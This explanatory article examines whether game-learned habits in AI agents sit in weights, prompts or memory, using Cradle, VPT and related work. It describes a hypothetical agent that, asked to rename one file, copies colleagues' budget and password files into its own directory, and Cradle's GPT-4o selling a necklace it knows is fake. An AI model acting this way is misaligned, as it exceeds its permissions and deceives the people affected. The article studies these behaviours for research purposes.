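# Where game habits can reside in AI agents: prompted frozen models and policies trained on gameplay

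## Two ways to build a game-playing agent, and what a game habit is

A game-playing agent is a program that plays a video game by itself, usually by reading the screen and sending key presses and mouse movements. For decades, researchers built each such program for a single game. Newer agents are built around a large neural network, play many commercial games, and often operate desktop software too.

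Developers build these newer agents in two ways. One is to leave a general-purpose model as its maker released it and write software around it that supplies instructions, screenshots and stored notes, then carries out the model's replies. This software is a prompted framework, and the unchanged model is a frozen model. In *Cradle*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4o in such a framework and had it play the western game Red Dead Redemption 2. The other way is to train the network itself on gameplay, which produces a game-trained policy. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) did this for Minecraft with about 70,000 hours of online video.

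Both designs remain in use. In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran six unmodified models, including GPT-6 Astra, on tasks modelled on missions from Grand Theft Auto V. They also further trained the smallest, Qwen3.8-27B, on navigation tasks in the same environment. Either kind of agent may pick up ways of behaving from the games it plays. The design may affect where in the agent this behaviour resides and whether it appears when the agent does other work.

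### Weights, prompt and memory

A neural network turns input into output through a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training sets, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

The prompt is the text that a developer writes and the software sends to the model with each request. It typically describes the task, the rules and the available actions.

Memory is whatever the software keeps from earlier steps and feeds back to the model. Language models are stateless (*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, 2023), so nothing carries over between calls unless something outside the model stores it. Episodic memory holds records and summaries of what the agent saw, thought and did. Procedural memory holds skills, usually short programs, that the agent can retrieve and run again.

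A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has seen to its next action. One formula covers both designs:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p, m_t, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $\theta$ the weights, $p$ the prompt, $m_t$ the memory the software supplies at that moment, and $o_t$ the current screen. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", so the policy gives each possible action a probability and the agent samples an action from those probabilities. In front of a closed chest, the policy might give "open" a probability of 0.7 and "walk past" 0.2, with the rest spread over other actions. An action can be a single key press or a call to a stored program, whose code then determines the key presses.

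The model receives $p$ and $m_t$ as one input, so the split between them is partly bookkeeping. It distinguishes text that a developer wrote ($p$) from text that accumulated as the agent ran ($m_t$).

In a prompted framework, play changes $m$ and sometimes $p$, when a developer or the agent rewrites the instructions based on results. The weights stay the same however long the agent plays. Gameplay training changes $\theta$ in two main ways.

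Behavioural cloning trains a network on recordings of people playing. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the probability that the network gives to the human's action at each recorded moment. It does this by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$, where $a_t$ is now the human's action (in VPT, a second network's estimate of it). The loss does not depend on why the player acted, so if players open nearly every chest they pass, the network lowers its loss by giving a high probability to opening them.

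In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a program scores the result, and training makes actions that led to reward more likely. Rewarding an agent for each item it collects therefore strengthens its tendency to collect. OpenAI did this with its Minecraft model, rewarding it for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

The two designs overlap more than the formula may suggest. A frozen model's $\theta$ can contain game behaviour from the start, because its maker may have trained it on game guides, gameplay video or anything else before releasing it. Game-trained policies often come with prompts and memory. At each step, the agent in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), which was trained on several commercial games, receives a written instruction and a history of earlier frames, messages and reasoning.

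### What counts as a game habit

A game habit is a tendency, acquired from games, to act in a way that suits a game whether or not the current task calls for it. The running example is an agent that takes whatever it finds in containers. This is sensible in most adventure games, because designers put things in chests and cabinets for players to find, picking them up takes a second, and a key that looks useless may open a door ten hours later.

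Skill, knowledge and obedience can all look like a game habit from the outside. Opening a container is a skill. In Red Dead Redemption 2 the player has to hold down the R key for long enough, and Tan and colleagues found that when Cradle pressed it too briefly, nothing happened, with no visible sign of what had gone wrong. An agent can master this and still open cabinets only on request. Knowing that chests hold loot is also different from having a habit of opening them, since a model trained on game guides can state this fact when asked without opening anything. An agent may also open containers out of obedience. One task in the same game is to search a house for supplies, with on-screen instructions to hold R near items to pick them up, so an agent that empties the cabinets there is doing what the task requires.

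VPT's behavior comes closer to a habit. Baker and colleagues let their model play without instructions, and among other things it found villages and collected rare items from their chests. Since nobody had told it to do this, the tendency came from the videos. But looting makes sense in Minecraft, so this doesn't show whether the tendency would persist in a task that gave no reason for it.

Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024), which announced the first SIMA agent, also describes a control test in which the researchers removed language from the agent's training and input. The agent then behaved plausibly but aimlessly. For instance, it gathered resources, "a frequent behavior", when the task was to walk somewhere. The test shows what the policy does by default when nothing else guides it. It does not show the agent overriding an instruction, because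 the agent never received one.

Suppose an agent with the container habit is working in a file manager, and a user asks it to rename one report in a shared folder. The agent renames the report, then opens the neighbouring folders, unpacks a zip archive, and copies a budget spreadsheet and a list of passwords into its own working directory. The task required only the renaming. Folders and archives are containers too, and copying a file takes even less effort than picking up a can of beans. But files usually belong to somebody, who did not leave them there as a reward for exploring.

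A habit could also carry over as a specific keypress. In many file managers, an agent that pressed R in front of a folder would just select a file whose name starts with R, which is odd but nearly harmless. A more abstract habit is more worrying, but for it to carry over, the network must treat a folder as in some respect the same kind of thing as a chest. Whether networks do this is an empirical question.

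An agent that rummages through folders does not necessarily have a game habit. It may be looking for a file that the user misplaced, or its maker may have trained it to be thorough in office work. To show that the behaviour came from games, an experimenter needs to compare how the same agent does the same task with and without the weights, prompt or notes that came from play.

Those are the three places where a habit can reside, and each of them is a carrier. The container habit would look different in each:

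- In the weights, it is a raised probability of "open" and "take" whenever something closed appears on the screen. No line of text anywhere corresponds to it.
- In the prompt, it is a sentence such as "pick up anything useful", which a developer wrote for a game and forgot to delete when reusing the prompt for office work.
- In memory, it may be a summary to the effect that searching cabinets has paid off so far, or a stored program that walks round a room and opens everything in it.

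### Why the habit could leave the game

Game habits could hardly carry over to work if agents used separate controls for the two, as many earlier agents did. Developers wrote a special list of commands for each game, and a Minecraft agent whose only commands are "mine", "craft" and "attack" cannot operate a spreadsheet.

Agents increasingly use the same interface as people. Tan and colleagues pursue this aim under the name General Computer Control. Their agent takes in screen images and outputs keyboard and mouse operations, both in Red Dead Redemption 2 and in the mail program Outlook. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, reduces every agent's output to seven basic events, such as pressing a key, releasing it, moving the mouse and waiting. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed group, uses mouse movements, mouse clicks, key presses and a few extra actions for thinking and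 doing nothing. It applies one set of weights to games, websites and desktop applications.

In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) show that a shared interface can serve different kinds of task. They entered one agent design in four computer-vision competitions, changing only the software on the screen. One competition involved navigating a simulated building, and another involved marking the right part of a 3D scan, such as a drawer handle. The entries came first, second, third and sixth.

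Games do need some extra controls. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, started from models made for operating computers and had to add relative mouse motion (for turning a camera when no pointer is visible), held keys and simultaneous inputs. But these were added to a single list of actions, and the agent can still click and type. Instructions may not separate games from other computer tasks either. In one version of the tests by Chen and colleagues, the task appears only as text inside the first screenshot.

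So the interface is the same whether the agent is playing a game or doing other work. The agent can still tell a spreadsheet from a saloon in a game by looking at the image, and its prompt may state what kind of work it is doing. Separating the two therefore depends on how the model interprets the image and the prompt.

Developers also want skills learned in games to transfer to other computer tasks. OpenAI presented VPT as a step towards general computer-using agents, and *Game-TARS* adds examples of coding, research and desktop work to the later training so that the game player becomes a general computer user. If a game habit also carried over to office work, it would be an unwanted side effect of this transfer.

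### The claim, and what "risk" covers

The claim to test is that game-trained policies have a much higher risk of carrying a game habit into other work than prompted frameworks do. Training on gameplay changes a policy's weights, and those changes remain when the policy is used for other tasks. In a prompted framework, the model is the same one its maker shipped once the notes are deleted.

"Risk" in this claim has four aspects: how widely a habit applies, how long it lasts, whether anyone can see it, and how hard it is to remove. How much damage a habit does is a separate matter and depends largely on what the agent has permission to access. The two designs need not rank in the same order on all four aspects. Most of the published arguments concern memory in general and come from work that did not test for anything like the container habit.

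Habits in the weights may spread more widely than habits in notes, because $\theta$ takes part in every action while a note matters only when the software retrieves it. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, recommends testing whether a change to the weights alters only the intended behaviour or spreads unnoticed to unrelated contexts. Some evidence suggests that this spread has limits. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 120 training configurations in which competence with the interface carried over broadly, while competence tied to particular game worlds helped only in those worlds and related ones. If habits transfer in the same way, an agent might handle the mouse in office software as it did in games, but not carry over its habit of looting. The study did not measure habits, so this is a guess.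 Notes can also affect many kinds of task if a developer uses one store for all of them.

It is unclear whether a habit lasts longer in stored text or in a model's weights. A framework that starts each job with an empty memory loses the habit at once. One that keeps its notes may keep the habit indefinitely, and *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists long-term stability among the advantages of storing memory as text. In weights, new training can overwrite the results of old training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is usually unwanted, but it could gradually erase a game habit.

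The case for a sharp difference is stronger for visibility. Anyone can search a folder of notes for the word "cabinet", which is impossible with billions of weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026) also points out that when agents update their weights during use, no audit trail records where a change came from. But only the framework's notes are easier to inspect. The frozen model at its centre is just as hard to read as a trained policy, and its owner may know nothing about the games in its training data.

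How hard a habit is to remove also depends on where it is stored. Luo and colleagues observe that a developer can edit a faulty code skill, whereas an unreliable motor policy may need more training. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) adds that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) puts procedures into the weights without making them modular, so there is no separate piece to remove. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes such updates as hard to revise and prone to interfering with what else the model has learned. LoRA, a common training method that Chen and colleagues used, is an exception because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set. A developer who keeps that set in its own file can undo the gameplay training by not loading it, but this removes both the habit and the ability to play.

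## What a prompted framework keeps from play

Cradle is a good case for tracing where a habit could reside, because Tan and colleagues published its prompts and described its memory in detail. It has six modules: information gathering, self-reflection, task inference, skill curation, action planning and memory. Most of them send separate requests to the same frozen model, GPT-4o, each with its own written instructions. Whatever play adds to the agent is stored in files that the software keeps.

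### One cycle of play

Each cycle starts with a silent video clip of the screen, which the software recorded at two frames per second while the previous action ran. Anything that appears for less than half a second can fall between two frames.

Information gathering reduces this clip to text and a few marked-up images. For Red Dead Redemption 2, a subtitle detector selects the frames that contain text. GPT-4o transcribes the text and sorts it into categories such as dialogue, notifications and action guidance (hints about which key to press). To limit the number of requests, GPT-4o describes the visual content of only the last frame. It also names one type of object relevant to the task, and a separate detection program marks where those objects are.

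In self-reflection, GPT-4o looks at up to eight frames from the clip and judges whether the previous action worked. If the action failed, the model has to give the single most likely cause. One handwritten rule for Red Dead Redemption 2 excludes the explanation that the agent held a key too briefly, even though cabinets often stay shut for that reason.

Task inference sets the agent's current task. GPT-4o can propose a new task, which it labels as long, such as travelling to a town, or short, such as picking something up. The agent follows the new task for three cycles and then returns to the most recent long one, so a detour to pick up an item ends unless GPT-4o proposes it again.

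Skill curation writes new skills and saves them. Action planning then chooses what to do. GPT-4o receives the task, a short list of skills, recent screenshots, its last action and the reasons for it, the result of self-reflection, and a summary of earlier events. It works through a list of questions and writes a line of code that calls a skill. Sometimes it writes several actions in a row, but in this game the software runs only the first, because Tan and colleagues found that the second was often badly wrong.

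The software executes the action by turning the code into key presses and mouse movements. It pauses the game while it waits for the model's next reply, which can take up to a minute.

Episodic memory records all this in two parts. The short-term part keeps the screenshots, descriptions, actions and reasons from the last five cycles, and older records drop out. The long-term part is a single running summary, which GPT-4o rewrites as the game goes on:

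$$s_t = f_\theta(s_{t-1}, r_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the new summary, $s_{t-1}$ the old one, $r_t$ the recent records, and $f_\theta$ the frozen model following its instructions for summarising. A detail from an hour ago survives only if every rewriting since then has repeated it. If each rewriting kept a detail with probability 0.95, its chance of surviving would fall below one half after 14 rewritings. Details that matter to the current task presumably survive much longer. In the farming game Stardew Valley, the summary recorded how many days the agent had watered a parsnip, and the agent used this count to decide when to harvest it.

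### From an on-screen hint to a stored skill

Procedural memory has no such built-in forgetting. Take the hint to hold R near items, from the search for supplies. GPT-4o classifies it as action guidance and writes a small Python function. Tan and colleagues prescribe the form closely: the function's name may only use words from the hint, a comment has to explain what it does, and "hold" has to become a command that keeps the key down. Under these rules, the result would look roughly like this:

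```python
def pick_up_items():
    """
    hold "r" to pick up items
    """
    io_env.key_hold('r', 2)
```

The 2 is the number of seconds. The software checks that the code is valid, the comment has the right format, and no stored skill has the same name. It then saves the function with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its code and comment. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

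When the agent later needs to act, the software computes an embedding of the current task and compares it with that of every stored skill:

$$\text{similarity}(g, d) = \frac{e_g \cdot e_d}{\lVert e_g \rVert \, \lVert e_d \rVert}$$

Here $e_g$ is the embedding of the task and $e_d$ that of the skill's documentation. The value is highest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The software passes the $K$ most similar skills to GPT-4o, which picks one. If the task is to search another cabin for food, `pick_up_items` will probably be among those skills, and the agent can use it without seeing the hint again.

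The stored function contains a key, a duration and a description, but nothing about the house or whether picking things up was worthwhile. Using a skill does not raise its rank either, because the ranking depends only on similarity to the task. An agent could loot a thousand cabinets and `pick_up_items` would be no more likely to make the list for the next task, whereas in reinforcement learning a thousand rewarded lootings would make looting more probable. The store therefore holds skills rather than habits, and the frozen model decides each time whether to use them.

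Some of the skills came from Tan and colleagues rather than from play. They wrote `move_forward(duration)`, `turn(degree)` and `shoot(x, y)` because the game does not explain these controls clearly enough, and `fight()`, which throws several punches in quick succession, because one punch per request was too slow to win. For a shopping trip later in the game, they loaded all the necessary skills at the start because the agent had skipped the tutorial.

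The framework's skills for the pawn-shop game Dealer's Life 2 were all written by hand. One of them, `process_dialog()`, clicks the first option in a dialogue box to keep the game moving. That is a reasonable shortcut in a game with a few known screens, but the first option in an office program might be to overwrite a file. The function also relies on the game's buttons having fixed positions, so it might well miss the button elsewhere.

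Cradle's skill retrieval method follows that of Voyager, an earlier agent that used a language model to play Minecraft. According to Tan and colleagues, such agents received text from the game's internal interface and acted through predefined commands. Their stored programs therefore depend on the game, whereas a skill Cradle keeps from a game can at least run wherever the agent works next.

### Leaving the store in place for office work

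Tan and colleagues did not test what would happen if the agent were given its Red Dead Redemption 2 memory and asked to rename a report. For office and media software, they supplied separate skills for each application and saw no need to generate new ones. But the agent's design allows some predictions about the result.

Tan and colleagues describe retrieval as returning the $K$ most similar skills, with no minimum similarity. If the store held only game skills, GPT-4o would get a list of game skills to choose from, even if they had little to do with renaming. GPT-4o is also instructed not to use actions that aren't on the list, so the agent would probably make no progress.

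In a more realistic store, with both game and office skills, a function for renaming files should rank far above `pick_up_items`. Problems are more likely when the wording overlaps, for instance if the user asks the agent to pick up the latest figures from the budget folder. GPT-4o would then have to reject the game skill. If it did not, the agent would press R in the file manager, which is clumsy but not snooping.

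The check for duplicate names could also let a game skill called `confirm`, which clicks the left mouse button, block a new office skill of the same name that presses Enter. The agent might eventually correct this, since skill curation can also regenerate existing code.

Episodic memory would matter more at the beginning. The first requests would include the summary and records of the last few minutes of the game. The records would drop out after five cycles, but the summary could last longer. The model is instructed to write descriptions and not suggestions, so the summary should not contain advice such as "always check the cabinets". But it could record that the player searched some cabinets and found food. Experiments that vary an agent's memory could test whether a model would take this as a reason to search folders. Tan and colleagues report that irrelevant information in long prompts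 easily distracted GPT-4V and GPT-4o, and that too many old screenshots could make the models confuse past and present. An old game history could therefore make an agent perform worse without passing on any habit.

Deleting the skills and the summary easily removes what the agent itself has stored from play, unless someone has kept the logs to train another model, a use that Tan and colleagues suggest in their conference slides.

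### Game wording in the prompts

The prompts contain more game-specific rules for how to play than the memory does, and the developers wrote them by hand. In the instructions for Red Dead Redemption 2, Tan and colleagues tell the model to prefer a gun if the task doesn't specify a weapon, and a person if it doesn't specify a target. If an action is unavailable in one place, the agent must move to another. If the character dies, it must retry from the last checkpoint.

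The rule closest to the container habit applies when the agent is exploring a place and is about to leave it. The agent must then turn sharply to face the inside again. In the game, this keeps the character from wandering out of a house it should be searching. In office work, a similar rule could keep an agent looking through a folder after it had found the right file. But the game's rule is worded in terms of turning a character, so a model might well ignore it in a file manager.

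Written rules do not reliably produce the behaviour they describe. Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a 14-step plan for the city-building game Cities: Skylines, from the first road to the residential and industrial zones. GPT-4o frequently failed to follow the plan and left out important facilities such as the water pumping station. A sentence in the prompt may therefore carry a game habit, but someone has to check whether it affects what the agent does.

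Some game wording remains in the prompts for other software. A prompt for classifying screenshots of the video editor CapCut still describes the model as an assistant that assesses the user's progress in Red Dead Redemption 2, and its sample answer is "map". The task-inference prompts for CapCut and the photo editor Meitu mention tasks "in the game". Wording also carried over between games. The planning prompt for Cities: Skylines gives the model control of "the game character", although the player is a city planner with no character to move.

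These leftovers probably did little damage. The CapCut prompt asks only for a label, and Tan and colleagues do not report any effect. But the leftovers show that developers copy game instructions into prompts for other work and forget to remove them. They also show that being visible in the prompt does not guarantee that an instruction will be removed. A text search for "Red Dead" would have found the sentence in a second, but it still appeared in the published appendix.

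### What the agent achieved

Tan and colleagues presented Cradle at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, with results for four games, five applications and OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. The experiments used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparisons between versions of the framework still give some idea of what the modules contribute. The table shows how many of five runs succeeded at each of five tasks from Red Dead Redemption 2 and at growing a parsnip in Stardew Valley.

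| Version | Follow Dutch | Follow Micah | Hitch horse | Protect Dutch | Search for supplies | Grow parsnip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Cradle with GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| No task inference | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No task inference, self-reflection or episodic memory | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text descriptions in place of images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full Cradle with Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

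The fourth version imitates Voyager, but it mainly tests what happens when the agent cannot see. The second and third imitate other well-known designs and differ from the full framework in more than one respect. Tan and colleagues attribute the gap between the second version and full Cradle to both procedural memory and task inference, so the table does not isolate the effect of stored skills. It does suggest that the surrounding software matters a great deal even when the weights stay the same, since GPT-4o failed at four of the six tasks without it.

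The search for supplies is the task most relevant to the container habit, and Cradle completed it in only one of five runs. On the project page, Tan and colleagues explain that the agent had trouble locating objects and circled the house aimlessly, and that it took many more steps because the room was full of interactive items unrelated to the task. Poor vision is enough to explain why the agent fiddled with irrelevant objects, though this behavior looks a lot like a looting habit.

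The same page lists about 8,000 steps in total for the first two missions, including retries. The missions took 98 minutes of game time, compared with an average of 67 for human players. In the pawn shop, the agent made an average profit of about 40% in a week, partly because it haggled cautiously, in small increments, and lost fewer deals than the human players did.

Tan and colleagues tested 25 tasks in the five applications. The share of successful runs ranged from 88% in Chrome to 44% in Meitu, with 60% in Outlook. On the OSWorld benchmark, Cradle completed 7.8% of the tasks, compared with 5.0% for GPT-4o without the framework. The framework made no difference on the benchmark's office tasks.

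None of these tests could have revealed a game habit carried over through memory, because the agent did the office tasks without its game memory. Success rates would also be a poor way to detect such a habit, since an agent that sent the requested email and then read the rest of the inbox would still have succeeded. Step counts are somewhat more informative. Cradle took about twice as many steps as people did in the applications, and the extra steps could include unnecessary actions, but Tan and colleagues attribute most of them to misplaced clicks.

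### What the frozen model brings along

Emptying the memory and rewriting the prompts would not remove any game content that GPT-4o itself contains. OpenAI trained the model on large amounts of internet data, which may well include walkthroughs that list the contents of every chest, forum posts about the best weapons, and adventure stories in which people search abandoned houses. OpenAI has not published the data, so outsiders cannot check.

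Tan and colleagues found that in Red Dead Redemption 2, GPT-4V could not tell which way the arrow on the minimap was pointing, and GPT-4o could do so only sometimes. Both models failed to recognise icons for common keys, and both misjudged how far to turn the character when aiming and how long an action should last. Tan and colleagues attribute these errors to the lack of a world model, an understanding of what each action in the game would lead to.

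This is good evidence that the models had not mastered the game before Cradle started it, but much weaker evidence that they had no game habits. It is easy to learn from written guides that chests contain loot but hard to learn how many degrees to turn, so a model could have absorbed the fact about chests without being able to walk a character to one.

Some of the models' mistakes suggest that they drew on general knowledge of games. When Tan and colleagues showed GPT-4o a hint with an icon for the left Shift key, which makes the horse go faster, the model read the icon as an L and explained that this was the left analog stick on a controller. GPT-4V read it as "L 1", the name of a controller button, and mentioned that many games use the W key to move forward. Both models filled in what they could not see with conventions from other games. This was a sensible guess because the picture came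 from a game, and it is weak evidence of what they would do with a spreadsheet.

Other tendencies also seem to come from the model. With the same framework, Claude 3 Opus moved the character in Stardew Valley much more often than OpenAI's model did, so it often failed to stand in front of the crop. In Outlook, Cradle tended to click the button for a new email, despite an instruction in the published prompt to prefer the keyboard. Neither appears to be a game habit, but they show that a frozen model has tendencies of its own, which persist when the memory is empty and sometimes despite contrary instructions in the prompt.

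The prompt and the weights can also produce a behaviour together. The sentence about Red Dead Redemption 2 in the CapCut prompt does not recommend any particular action, but it could make game-like actions more probable if the model had learned from its training data how people play such games. Deleting the sentence would then stop the behaviour but leave the tendency in the weights, where another prompt that mentions a game could trigger it.

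### Tracing a single decision

Cradle's design shows where a habit could be, but not whether the agent has one. Even a log of its reasoning may not be enough to tell, as a deal in Dealer's Life 2 illustrates.

The agent bought a jewelled necklace without knowing its value. When it tried to sell the necklace, a customer called it a fake, and an on-screen warning confirmed this. The agent then accepted another buyer's offer of $11,400, reasoning that the profit was substantial even though the necklace was fake. It made 145% on the deal. Tan and colleagues describe this as a strategic decision under the instruction to prioritise profit, and note the risk to the shop's reputation in the game.

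GPT-4o may have deceived the customer only because it was instructed to prioritise profit. It may instead have treated the deception as acceptable because it recognised a game, where no real customer loses money, or it might have done the same in a real shop. In its recorded reasoning, GPT-4o mentions only the profit, which is consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to repeat the sale without the instruction, and then present the same shop to the model as a real business.

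## What training on gameplay puts into the weights

GPT-4o had tendencies of its own before it was used in Cradle, so the source of any particular behaviour was hard to establish. VPT is a simpler case because it contains no language model and learned to act only from recordings of people playing Minecraft. Its behaviour in the game comes from those recordings, from the rewards OpenAI added later, or from mistakes in learning.

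### From web video to a policy

Web videos of Minecraft show the screen but not the keys the player pressed, so Baker and colleagues had to recover the actions before they could train a policy to imitate them.

The researchers first paid contractors to play normally while software recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse, which produced 1,962 hours of labelled play. They used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that takes a stretch of video and infers which action the player took at each moment. The task is fairly easy because the network is given the footage after each moment as well as before it. If a block of wood cracks and breaks over the next few seconds, the player must have been holding the attack button. On recordings kept out of training, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of labelled play, costing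 about $2,000, would have been nearly as good.

Next, Baker and colleagues searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. They trained another network on 8,800 labelled images to pick out the "clean" parts, which came to about 70,000 hours. Clean clips showed survival mode, in which players start with nothing, and had no logo or streamer's face over the picture. They did not filter the clips by how players treated villagers or animals.

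The inverse dynamics model then labelled the 70,000 hours with actions, and Baker and colleagues trained a policy with half a billion weights to predict them:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

In this formula, the inverse dynamics model $p_{\text{IDM}}$ receives the whole clip, up to the last frame $o_T$, while the policy $\pi_\theta$ receives only the frames up to the present one, $o_t$. The policy therefore has to predict what the player is about to do. To do that, it has to learn what players usually want as well as how the game works, and this is how players' habits can get into the weights.

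### Why cloning copies the players' frequencies

Suppose that 100 recordings contain the same situation, with the player standing in front of a closed chest. In 70 of them the player opens it, and in 30 the player walks past. If the network gives "open" a probability of $q$, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.5$ the loss is 0.693, and at $q = 0.7$ it is 0.611. At $q = 0.99$ it rises to 1.389, because each of the 30 players who walked past now adds a loss of 4.6. The slope of the curve, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero at 0.7, so the loss is lowest when $q$ matches the players' own frequency. A policy cloned perfectly from these players would therefore open such a chest in about seven cases out of ten, rather than always doing what most of them did.

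The frequency the network learns depends on everything in its input. If players open 95% of the chests in empty ruins but only 40% of those with a villager standing nearby, the network lowers its loss by learning both rates. Cloning can therefore teach restraint as well as looting, as long as the players showed restraint and something on the screen predicts when. Minecraft gives players little reason for restraint, since villagers do not react when someone empties their chests.

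The calculation does not apply to situations that never occurred in the recordings. A value of 0.7 for chests implies no particular value for folders. The value for folders depends on how the network generalises, which the loss does not determine.

Even inside the game, a real policy only approximates the players. VPT made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Part of the gap may be because VPT learned from web players, many of whom were probably less skilled than the contractors. Another likely cause is distributional shift. A small mistake takes the policy into a situation that no player recorded, where it is more likely to make another. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), a report on a competition entry, calls this a commonly cited main limitation of behavioural cloning.

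Baker and colleagues also found that the policy's loss on the contractors' recordings started to rise after seven passes through the training data, while its loss on web video kept falling. They suggest that the contractors may play differently from people who post videos, or that the two sets of recordings may look different. If the contractors do play differently, the policy was learning the style of a particular group of players.

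### What VPT did without being asked

VPT takes no instructions, so all of its behaviour is default behaviour. Baker and colleagues placed it in new Minecraft worlds for an hour at a time. It took items from village chests, hunted wild animals, killed the zombies that appear at night, ate berries and mushrooms, and made dyes from flowers. It also learned pillar jumping, which means climbing straight up by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot.

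Random key presses would hardly ever produce such sequences. Collecting even one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a policy that pressed the attack button half the time would manage this once in $2^{60}$ attempts. So the players in the videos are by far the most plausible source of these sequences.

Further training changed these tendencies. Baker and colleagues asked contractors to build a basic house in ten minutes, mainly from wood, sand and dirt, and fine-tuned VPT on the recordings. The new policy made 213 times as many crafting tables and learned to make wooden and stone tools. It also raided villages and hunted animals more often. Baker and colleagues give no counts for the raids and do not explain them. The contractors may have taken building materials from villages, or the policy may have become better at reaching and exploiting them. Either way, someone who knew only that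 the new data showed people building houses would probably not have predicted more raids.

Fine-tuning on gameplay does not always add new behaviours. When Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT on web videos of the first few minutes of a game, crafting increased 5.5 times, but they saw no new behaviours.

These observations are good evidence that a policy copies what players do and that more gameplay training can strengthen a behaviour nobody asked for, but they all come from Minecraft. VPT was trained only on Minecraft, so in a file manager it would probably move the mouse without purpose. It is more practical to ask whether looting carries over to office work in agents that can also read a folder name and understand a request to rename a file.

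### What reinforcement learning keeps and strengthens

Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to teach the policy to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. Catastrophic forgetting became a problem, because while the agent learns to chop logs, it can lose skills it will need only much later, such as smelting iron.

Their remedy was a penalty for moving away from the policy that existed before reinforcement learning. In simplified form, training maximises

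$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \right]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the earlier policy, which stays frozen, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the earlier policy opened a chest with probability 0.7, a shift to 0.6 costs only 0.02, but a shift to 0.1 costs 1.03 (both before multiplying by $\beta$).

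With the penalty, the best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57% and 12%. An otherwise similar run without the penalty stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes, and its agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think it probably lost the later skills while practising the early ones.

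The penalty applies equally to habits and skills. If looting a village earned nothing towards a pickaxe, reinforcement learning alone would not maintain the tendency, and it might fade. The penalty pulls the probability back towards 0.7 whenever training shifts it, unless the reward has a stronger opposite effect. Developers who use the penalty to protect useful skills should therefore expect it to protect any looting habit too. This is an inference from the formula, because Baker and colleagues do not report how often the agents raided villages after reinforcement learning.

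Reinforcement learning can also strengthen behaviour that it does not directly reward. Ouyang and colleagues first trained their agent, Player-1, on 16.4 hours of recorded play, about a fifth of it from OpenAI's Minecraft contractors and videos. They then had it practise in sixteen small games of their own and rewarded it for points. During the first 100 training steps, the share of turns in which the agent combined several keyboard or mouse inputs rose from 64.7% to 93.2%, although it was not rewarded for combining them. The increase presumably came about because aiming while firing, or turning while running, earns more points.

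Some of what the agent learned carried over to Minecraft, which was not among the sixteen games. The smaller version's success rate rose from 12.5% to 52.3% on combat tasks but only from 6.6% to 10.4% on gathering tasks. Seven of the sixteen games were about aiming or combat, which may explain the difference.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also predict a player's actions correctly by relying on something that accompanies an action in the recordings but does not cause it. Researchers call this causal confusion.

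*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driver braking for an obstacle to show how a network can learn the wrong cue from recordings. The obstacle stays in view for a while, so the brake light is usually already on while the driver keeps braking. A network trained on such recordings may learn to treat the brake light as the signal to brake. It will then predict most of the recorded actions correctly but fail to brake when a new obstacle appears.

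They built a small artificial version of this problem. The network received two facts, whether there was an obstacle and whether the brake light was on, along with three random numbers. They measured what it had learned with

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on})$$

A high value means the network brakes for obstacles rather than for the light. Networks with more layers reached a high value faster. Networks with no hidden layers made no progress in training, although they could have represented the correct rule.

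Yue and colleagues then looked for the same fault in Open-P2P, a set of game-playing policies with up to 1.2 billion weights. These policies receive the recent video and their own recent actions, so they can learn to ignore the video and repeat the last action, which is usually right because players hold keys down for many frames. To test for this, the researchers replaced some video frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and measured how much the policy's output changed. Larger models generally responded more to the video, and so did models trained on more data, except when the dataset was very small. This suggests that scale reduces the problem but does not show that it removes it.

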